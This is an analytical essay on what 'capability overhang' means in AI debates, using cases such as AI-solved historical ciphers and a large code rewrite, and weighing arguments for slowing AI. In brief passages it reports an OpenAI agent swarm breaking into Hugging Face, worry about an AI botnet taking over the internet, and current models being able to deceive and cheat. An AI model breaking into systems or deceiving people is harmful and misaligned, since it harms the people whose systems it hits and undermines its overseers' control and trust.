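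*GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account of a similar case. A user asked the model only to see whether it could break any of the unbroken messages on a website about Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War. The model chose a message, guessed that a repeated place name appeared in the text, and wrote software to search for settings that fitted the guess. Wartime code-breakers attacked Enigma in much the same way, so the method was about 80 years old, but nobody had successfully applied it to that message.

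But new models had just arrived. On 17 September, prinz (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra Solves a WWI German Radio Cipher* that the model had solved a cipher from a well-known list of 50 unsolved ones, and Mollick was still calling GPT-6 Astra "new" the next day. Earlier in the year, Tomokiyo had recorded on his blog, Cryptiana (2026), that AI failed at a task he considered simple. In *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, the historian Breen (2026) thinks historians working with the current models could produce numerous advances, and adds that this wasn't true as recently as last year.

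The closest thing to a before-and-after test is in Jaff (2026), *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich*. Jaff had spent months trying to get leading models to solve an important cipher, without a verified success. In August Fable 5.1 solved a puzzle of 64 numbers, published by Sir Thomas Urquhart in 1653, in 44 minutes. The book has 32 numbered wishes just before the puzzle, and each line of the puzzle has 32 numbers. Each number picks out a word in the matching wish, and the first letters of those words spell a rhyming prayer for Charles II. (Commenters on Schneier on Security's *claude fable solves a historical cipher* (2026) have linked to a claimed refutation, but it would be hard to get 64 letters of rhyming English by chance.)

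Jaff suspects that other models might have solved it too, because the clue was so simple, and thinks human attention was the bottleneck. The earlier failures are evidence against this, but they aren't decisive, because Fable 5.1 was free to look for a cipher it could solve and the earlier models may have been working on harder ones.

Much of the ability was probably new, and the backlog that had built up over the years was mostly unsolved puzzles. A more direct check would be to give a model from the spring the ciphers solved in September, with the same budget and no access to the published answers. If it solved most of them, the ability already existed in the spring and there was a real overhang.

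Either way, ciphers pass all four tests unusually well. A hobbyist can solve a cipher alone, and a model release gives every hobbyist the same new tool on the same day. The texts were already online. A correct solution is easy to recognise because it turns nonsense into sensible text, so little work remains once the model has finished. Even so, Tomokiyo expects that some ciphers could stay unsolved for years because too little data exists to help with them.

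### Rewriting very large programs

Software companies have long avoided rewriting large programs from scratch. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) cites a famous essay from 2000 that called Netscape's decision to do so the worst strategic mistake a software company can make. It also lists recent rewrites at Shopify, X, Discord, GitHub and Bun.

Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator, Sumner (2026), describes using AI to translate 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig into Rust in 11 days in May. The AI work would have cost around $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, and says the team would never have done it by hand.

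At its peak the job ran about 64 copies of Claude. One copy wrote each piece of code, and at least two others, which saw only the changes, checked them for faults. At first, some copies undid each other's work within minutes, until Sumner changed the instructions to forbid the commands responsible. Two days after the first full run of the project's automatic tests, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. The finished version still introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed.

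Several gaps closed together here. Sumner works at Anthropic and used a version of Fable 5 that the public didn't have yet, so outsiders faced a release gap. He also relied on a new Claude Code feature for running many copies of the model in loops, and says he would otherwise have had to write his own harness. Since the model and the feature were both new, we can't tell from this project how much each contributed.

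Agents had some of this ability earlier. In December 2025, an engineer at OpenAI had Codex start rewriting a small tool from Kotlin into Rust. By 2026, agents could do the same kind of work on far larger programs. Toub's *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) says that a rewrite on the scale of 800,000 lines "wasn't affordable before agents". GitHub's rewrite took about 14.5 weeks, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), perhaps partly because the team made the change in 128 stages and kept releasing new versions throughout. The rewrites seem to reflect mainly new ability and lower cost, with at most a modest overhang in the smaller programs that agents could already have handled.

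Bun could move so fast because its developers had already done the slowest part, which was building up tests with more than a million checks. They had written the tests in a third language, TypeScript, so the same tests worked on both the old and new versions. A company without such tests would have to write them first or have people compare the two programs by hand.

Claude Code, which runs on Bun, switched to the Rust version on 17 June. Sumner, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), says Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux but that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". He intended this, because the aim was to prevent crashes and leaks without changing what the program does. Still, the rewrite shows that a year's worth of engineering can be done in 11 days without causing a comparable jump for users.

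### A year of rising ability and flat reported profits

In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37% of respondents credited AI with some effect on operating profit, almost the same share as the year before. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, the length of software tasks models could handle rose about sevenfold in a year.

The profit figure fails all four tests. No single actor can raise profits across thousands of companies, and no event that year made them all reorganise at once. Most had slow work to do first, and even a company that had finished it could lose the gain to competition. The share can stay flat while effects grow at the companies already counted, so the survey doesn't prove that AI had no more effect than the year before. It does show that AI's ability can rise by a very large amount while a widely quoted measure barely changes.

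### How many small jumps can look smooth

A real jump can shock a programmer or a hobbyist code-breaker while national figures hardly move. Suppose the economy has 1,000 kinds of work of equal size, each with an eightfold use gap that closes within a single week. In each kind, AI does 1 unit of work before the jump and 8 units afterwards. If the jumps are spread evenly over ten years, about two happen each week. The total then rises almost in a straight line from 1,000 to 8,000 units. It grows by about 13 units a week, which is 1.3% in the first week and less than 0.2% in the last.

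Suppose 300 of the 1,000 kinds of work are held back by the same obstacle, such as the lack of a model reliable enough to work without constant checking. When such a model arrives, all 300 can jump in the same week. If that happens at the start, the total more than triples, from 1,000 to 3,100. If the obstacle holds back only ten kinds of work, the total rises by 7%. A forecast of a sudden change across the economy therefore needs an argument that many gaps share an obstacle. That obstacle could be a ban on certain uses, if a government lifted it everywhere at once, or price, if one cheaper model made many tasks worth automating.

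The slow steps also become less of a safeguard once firms have completed them. A company that has spent two years connecting an AI bookkeeper to its ledger, settling permissions and training staff can switch to a much better model on the day it comes out. If thousands of companies have done the same, one release reaches them all at once. Christiano argued that improving agents early would leave fewer easy gains for later, but early work on connections and permissions could make later jumps larger. The size of those jumps would depend on whether the firms could also check, approve and sell the extra work.

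## Checking whether an argument changes the meaning of "overhang"

Good numbers don't rescue an argument that uses "overhang" for spare chips in one sentence and for unused software in the next. Philosophers call this equivocation, and it's easy to miss because every sentence can be true when read alone. A simple test catches most cases:

1. Write the argument out as premises and a conclusion.
2. Wherever "overhang" appears, replace it with the two levels the writer is comparing, and say whose levels they are.
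3. Check whether each premise is still true and whether the conclusion still follows.

For example, someone might argue that AI bookkeeping has a large overhang, that overhangs close suddenly, and that many bookkeepers will therefore suddenly lose their jobs. The overhang is clearly large in the sense of an elicitation gap, since Claude Fable 5 did far better on the accounting benchmark with a bigger budget. The claim that overhangs close suddenly fits spare chips best. Replacing "overhang" with these two meanings gives this argument: a leading model does much better accounting when it can spend more, and developers can quickly switch their chips to running a new model, so many bookkeepers will suddenly lose their jobs. Both premises are fine, but the conclusion doesn't follow. It would need evidence that firms already have a reliable AI bookkeeper, aren't using it, and will all start at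 about the same time.

Before rejecting an argument, it's worth trying each sense of "overhang" in every line, because a careless writer may have meant one workable sense throughout. If none of them works, the next step is to look for the smallest change that would fix the argument, ideally one that the writer would recognise as what they meant.

The table lists four common mistakes.

| Mistake | Example | Repaired version |
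|---|---|---|
| Changing the sense mid-argument | "AI bookkeeping has a big overhang and overhangs close suddenly, so the jobs will go suddenly." | "Models do better accounting when they can spend more. Jobs will go as fast as firms come to trust the results." |
| Counting one gap twice | "A better scaffold would double the work the model gets right, and a better product would double it again." | "Better software around the model would double the work it gets right, whoever writes it." |
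| Treating a lag as a gap | "Firms are two years behind, so two years of gains are about to arrive at once." | "Firms get each gain about two years late. Use will outpace ability only while that delay is shrinking." |
| Assuming a gap must close | "AI can reconcile accounts, so every firm will soon have it do so." | "Firms will have AI reconcile accounts where that costs less than doing it by hand, including the checking." |

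A forecast can also count the same chips twice if it includes in full both the gain from running a great many copies of a developer's newest model and the gain from a larger training run than its last one. The developer can't use the same chips for both at once.

A gap can also become irrelevant before anyone closes it. Testers never established how much GPT-3.5 could do with the best possible scaffold, and hardly anyone is still trying, because better models have replaced it.

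### Does slowing AI shrink overhangs or enlarge them?

In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called on AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. Later that month, Thompson argued in *Frontier Overhangs* that a slowdown would also be good for the companies' business. He wrote that models had improved so fast that overhangs had formed, and that slower improvement would reduce them. But opponents of a pause have long argued that slowing AI down makes the overhang bigger.

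In the older argument, "overhang" means the gap between the largest training run a lab could quickly do and the largest so far. A limit on the size of runs widens this gap because chips keep accumulating. Once the limit ends, labs could do much larger runs, though they might not fully catch up.

Thompson calls one of his overhangs "the capability overhang" and discusses it through coding agents and the software around them. The natural reading is a product gap and a use gap together:

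1. Models have improved faster than companies have built products on them and customers have learned to use them.
2. What models can do has therefore pulled ahead of what people do with them.
3. If models improved more slowly while products and customers kept moving at their present speed, that gap would shrink.
4. The AI companies would benefit from having the time.

The older argument is about training runs and Thompson's is about customers, so both can be correct about the same policy. In the table, the same two-year slowdown has opposite effects on the two gaps.

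| Ratio | Today | In two years at full speed | In two years with a slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| What models can do, to what people do with them | 8 | 16 | 4 |
| Largest run the biggest site could do, to largest run so far | 4 | 1.8 | 44 |

The figures for use are invented. Use doubles every year, while ability doubles every 8 months at full speed and every 24 months with the slowdown. The training figures are the earlier estimates based on Epoch AI's data: runs grow fivefold a year unless a limit holds them at today's size, and the biggest site grows 11-fold in two years. The 11-fold figure was a high estimate, so the 44 is probably too high as well. The slowdown halves the gap between ability and use and makes the gap in training runs 11 times as large. Adding the two effects makes no sense, because 44 times the chips doesn't mean 44 times the ability or work.

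Thompson's conclusion also requires a fairly severe slowdown. In this example use doubles every 12 months, so the gap shrinks only if ability takes longer than that to double. If labs slowed to a doubling every 10 months, the gap would still grow from 8 to about 10.6. Somebody could loosely call that a reduction, because the gap would otherwise have reached 16, but customers would be further behind than they are today. Customers might also slow down. A firm that rushed to adopt AI because it was alarmed by every new model could well relax once the models changed more slowly.

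Combining the two arguments leads to a mistake. Somebody might argue that overhangs are dangerous because they can be released suddenly, and that slowing AI reduces overhangs, so slowing AI makes a sudden jump less likely. The first premise comes from the argument about chips and the second from the argument about customers. Opponents of a slowdown can make the same mistake in reverse, by telling a company that wants its customers to catch up that a pause would make its problem worse.

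Both camps could accept this repaired version of the argument: "A slowdown would give people time to make use of existing models. But if it ended abruptly, labs could scale up abruptly, so it should end gradually."

Citing Thompson in support of a slowdown on safety grounds also changes his conclusion, which is that slowing down would be strategically useful for the leading labs. He believes Amodei's concern about safety is sincere but rejects the doomsday reasoning behind it.

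Even that claim depends on who closes the gap. Thompson quotes Satya Nadella as saying that Microsoft's Copilot will run on Microsoft's own harness, which can switch between models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. If models improve slowly, Microsoft has more time to improve that harness. That narrows the gap between models and products, but part of the benefit goes to Microsoft, which would like to treat the labs' models as interchangeable.

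### What "pacing" does to each gap

"Pacing" also has several meanings, and they affect the gaps differently. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) defines it as deliberately running frontier research and development below its maximum speed while continuing to deploy AI. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified level of ability. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) describes it as choosing the speed of development. Leicht contrasts this with a pause, which he considers a blunder because progress would later resume from a worse position.

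Parrack's definition of pacing includes continued deployment, so people could still catch up with existing models. Lifland and colleagues' definition neither requires nor rules out continued deployment. A government could meet it while banning every new AI product, and the use gap might then not shrink at all.

The most concrete proposal shows how one policy can affect several gaps. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want AI companies to disclose how they divide up their computing power, with an independent auditor to check, and then to move much of it away from work that makes models more capable. They give an example, which is an illustration and not any company's real data:

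| What the chips do | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serve customers | 19% | 51% |
| Research and training that make models more capable | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Sit idle | 7% | 7% |

The share of chips sitting idle doesn't change here, though critics of a pause sometimes talk about unused chips. The company can serve about 2.7 times as much AI to its customers. That helps if a shortage of tokens was holding them back, but does very little if the obstacle was a month-end accounting process they hadn't changed.

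The company could also reverse the change on the day the policy ended by taking the chips back from customers, which would give it about 3.4 times as much computing power for improving its models. So this policy can shrink the use gap, leave no extra chips idle and still build up an overhang in the sense that worries opponents of a pause.

The size of that overhang depends on how the rule is written. If the rule limits capabilities work to a share of the company's chips, the possible increase stays at 3.4-fold however many chips the company buys. If the rule instead caps that work at a fixed amount of computing power, and the company's chips triple in a year (as the world's stock did in 2025), the possible increase grows to about tenfold in that year.

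Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to set up something more durable. This plan also partly addresses the worry about overhang, because labs couldn't reclaim the chips if a lasting regime replaced the cap.

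A company that keeps improving its models but stops releasing them widens the release gap, while giving its customers time to catch up with the models they already have.

### The gap that worries Amodei

Amodei argues for slowing down by comparing what models can do with how well people can prevent them from doing harm. He wants models' abilities to grow slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up. His argument doesn't depend on unused chips or slow adoption by customers.

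He gives two reasons for thinking that prevention is falling behind. The first is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it now helps to build the next generation of AI. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers).

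In this gap, protection lags rather than use, so it isn't an overhang in any of the senses above. Summarising Amodei as wanting to reduce the capability overhang would attribute Thompson's argument to him. The two gaps can also change independently. If every firm adopted today's models tomorrow, Thompson's gap would shrink a great deal, while Amodei's would stay the same or widen.

Amodei's argument depends on safety research continuing at close to full speed while progress in model abilities slows. He thinks it can, because current models are capable enough to deceive and cheat, which gives researchers plenty to study. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because trying to fix the alignment problems of those models would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could now greatly reduce the risk.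 If the most useful safety research has to wait for the next model, slowing the models would delay that research too, and much of the benefit would be lost.

The older argument about hardware applies here only to how a slowdown ends. If labs suddenly scaled up after two careful years, abilities could again advance faster than prevention. In his November follow-up, Amodei rejects stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable, and includes speed limits among his principles for legislation. While a speed limit stays in force, labs can't put all their accumulated chips to use at once. An opponent who says "pauses create overhangs" therefore has to explain why this limit would collapse or lapse abruptly.

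The subtitle of Rao's *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026) adapts a military saying: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". "Slow" and "fast" can't describe the same thing over the same period, so anyone who repeats the slogan has to decide what each word applies to.

The slogan could mean that models improve more in the end because labs have fewer accidents. Parrack considers this possible, and notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. Suppose a lab at full speed loses three months of the year to setbacks and makes nine months of progress. A lab running at 80% speed makes 9.6 months of progress if it has no setbacks, but only 8.8 if it loses even one month. On this reading, the slogan is true only if the slowdown is mild and prevents nearly all of the setbacks.

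It could instead mean that slower progress in models allows faster adoption, which is close to Thompson's argument but goes a step further. Slower progress would shrink the gap even if people adopted AI no faster than before. Adoption would speed up only if the slower pace helped it, for instance because a firm no longer expected its new system to be out of date within months.

Leicht suggests a political version of the argument. For an AI enthusiast, the worst case is a crackdown close to nationalisation, which Leicht thinks is most likely if AI moves so fast that policymakers respond drastically. A moderate slowdown now might therefore keep development going for longer. This version doesn't depend on an overhang in any sense, so evidence about chips or adoption can't refute it.

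### Altman's "less of a compute overhang"

In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that a slow takeoff seemed more likely if AGI arrived soon, "due to less of a compute overhang", and readers interpreted this in opposite ways.

One reader thought short timelines obviously meant a larger overhang, because developers could still spend far more on computing power than they were spending. If AGI arrived soon, there would be plenty of room to scale up. Another thought Altman meant that a long delay would make the problem worse. On this reading, if everybody stopped working on AGI for ten years, chips would improve so much that AGI could probably run on a small cluster or even a laptop.

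Some invented figures show that each reader had a point. Suppose developers could afford at most $1 trillion for a single training run. If a $10 billion run produces AGI soon, they can immediately scale up 100-fold. If AGI doesn't arrive until runs cost $500 billion, they can only double their spending. Altman's sentence is therefore backwards if "overhang" means room to scale up.

Now suppose the world's computing power doubles every year and the same AGI, needing the same computing power per copy, arrives eight years later. The world's chips could then run 256 times as many copies. Altman's sentence is correct if we measure overhang by the number of copies.

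But it might not be the same AGI. The reader who had found the sentence confusing pointed out that "ten-year timelines" covers two different histories. Researchers might work hard for ten years and succeed at the end, or they might stop for ten years and then build AGI almost at once. If they keep working, AGI probably comes out of one of the largest training runs of its day and may need a lot of hardware to run. Cheap chips clearly accumulate without being used for AGI only if researchers stop.

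Altman could probably accept this version: "If researchers stopped for years while chips kept improving, the first AGI could run in many more copies than if they built it soon, so takeoff would probably be faster." That is a reason not to stop for a long time and then start again, but a much weaker reason to hurry, because it doesn't cover researchers who carry on at a moderate pace.

### Mollick's claim about the next five years

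In June 2026 Mollick claimed that change over five or more years was now inevitable. A reader who remembers his use of the term "capability overhang" and associates overhangs with sudden change may conclude that he expects a jump.

He was predicting prolonged change. If use rises eightfold in five years, it doubles every 20 months, or grows by about 3.5% a month. If the same rise takes ten years, use grows by about 23% a year. Either rate would be very fast in most industries, but would leave time to retrain people and correct a bad rule. A use gap spread across an economy also scores poorly on the four tests for a sudden jump.

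Mollick's "five or more years" is a length of time, so anyone who predicts a jump from his claim is treating a lag as a gap. He attributes many current worries about AI to how slowly human systems and processes keep up with it, so he probably doesn't expect those systems to catch up in a week.

"Inevitable" is still a little strong. A gap shows that change is possible, but people may decide that some of the unused ability isn't worth the checking it requires, or a law may forbid its use. This version would keep nearly everything he wants to say: "Even if models stopped improving today, people could spend five years or more learning to use what already exists, and I expect many will."

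### From slow adoption to slow progress

Sceptics sometimes argue that if there were a large overhang, people would be using it, so the slow spread of AI shows that models aren't improving much. After substitution, the argument depends on the premise that people quickly start using new AI capabilities. The history of adoption suggests this is often false.

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, sets out a common view of superintelligence as three claims: AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and those systems will transform the world very shortly after they arrive. A person could consistently accept the first two claims, which are about ability, and reject the third, which is about its effects. A survey of daily use at work provides very little evidence about whether either of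 the first two is true.

The mistake is just as easy to make in reverse. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that readers who moved towards their view because GPT-5 was disappointing may not have understood that view. Their thesis doesn't depend on how fast models improve, so a new model's performance neither supports nor refutes it.

Slow adoption is still some evidence about models' ability, but its strength depends on who is slow to adopt. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that models have become much more useful and that they haven't. Large firms would have to reorganise, so slow adoption by them might be 90% likely even if models had improved, and certain if they hadn't. Seeing it should raise the probability that models haven't improved from 50% to only about 53%. Hobbyists can try a new model the day it is released, so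 slow adoption by them might be only 30% likely if models had improved, and again certain if they hadn't. Seeing it should raise the probability that models haven't improved from 50% to about 77%.

A sceptic could therefore fairly argue that most people who could start using AI without asking anyone haven't done so, so it probably isn't very useful for their work yet. Evidence for that would have to come from people with free access, some spare time and suitable tasks. It would also have to be recent, because a survey from before the latest models can't show that those models are no better.

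### From heavy users to unused ability

OpenAI found that heavy users use about seven times as much reasoning as typical users. This is a comparison between users, so it doesn't show that the typical user leaves six-sevenths of the tool's ability unused. The typical user might be leaving a third of the useful ability unused, or nearly all of it.

Some of the difference also comes from what users know. In Mollick's examples, an experienced accountant can glance at a spreadsheet and know something is wrong, and someone who knows a little about design will notice that AI keeps putting small headlines above the headlines on a web page and will tell it to stop. People without that knowledge may not realise there is anything to ask for.

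These examples differ in how easily others could copy them. Once the designer writes the instruction down, anybody can get the better page from the same model, but the accountant's ability to spot errors takes years to acquire. A firm could measure how much of the heavy users' advantage can be copied by giving typical users the same prompts, tools and time for a month. Any advantage the typical users gain comes from abilities the model already had and they weren't using. Much of the rest is probably due to the heavy users' own skill, or to their work suiting AI better.

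A careful version of the inference is that some people get far more from this tool than others with the same tasks, so the others could probably get more too, at least where they can copy what the heavy users do. OpenAI could accept this and still recommend training. But it could no longer imply how large the gap is, because the sevenfold figure doesn't measure how much of the heavy users' advantage others could copy.

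### When a loose use does no harm

Writers don't need to define "overhang" if the sentence is true and leads to the same action under every plausible sense of the word.

Suppose a manager tells the accounts department that there is a capability overhang and that everyone should spend an afternoon giving the model harder tasks. The staff may discover that better prompts help (an elicitation gap), that the chat window has no access to the ledger (a product gap), or that the model could always do a job nobody had thought to give it (a use gap). The afternoon is a sensible way to look for all three, so "overhang" is precise enough at this point. If the manager later has to choose between hiring an engineer to connect the model to the ledger and paying for staff training, the word is too vague because it doesn't distinguish between the gaps.
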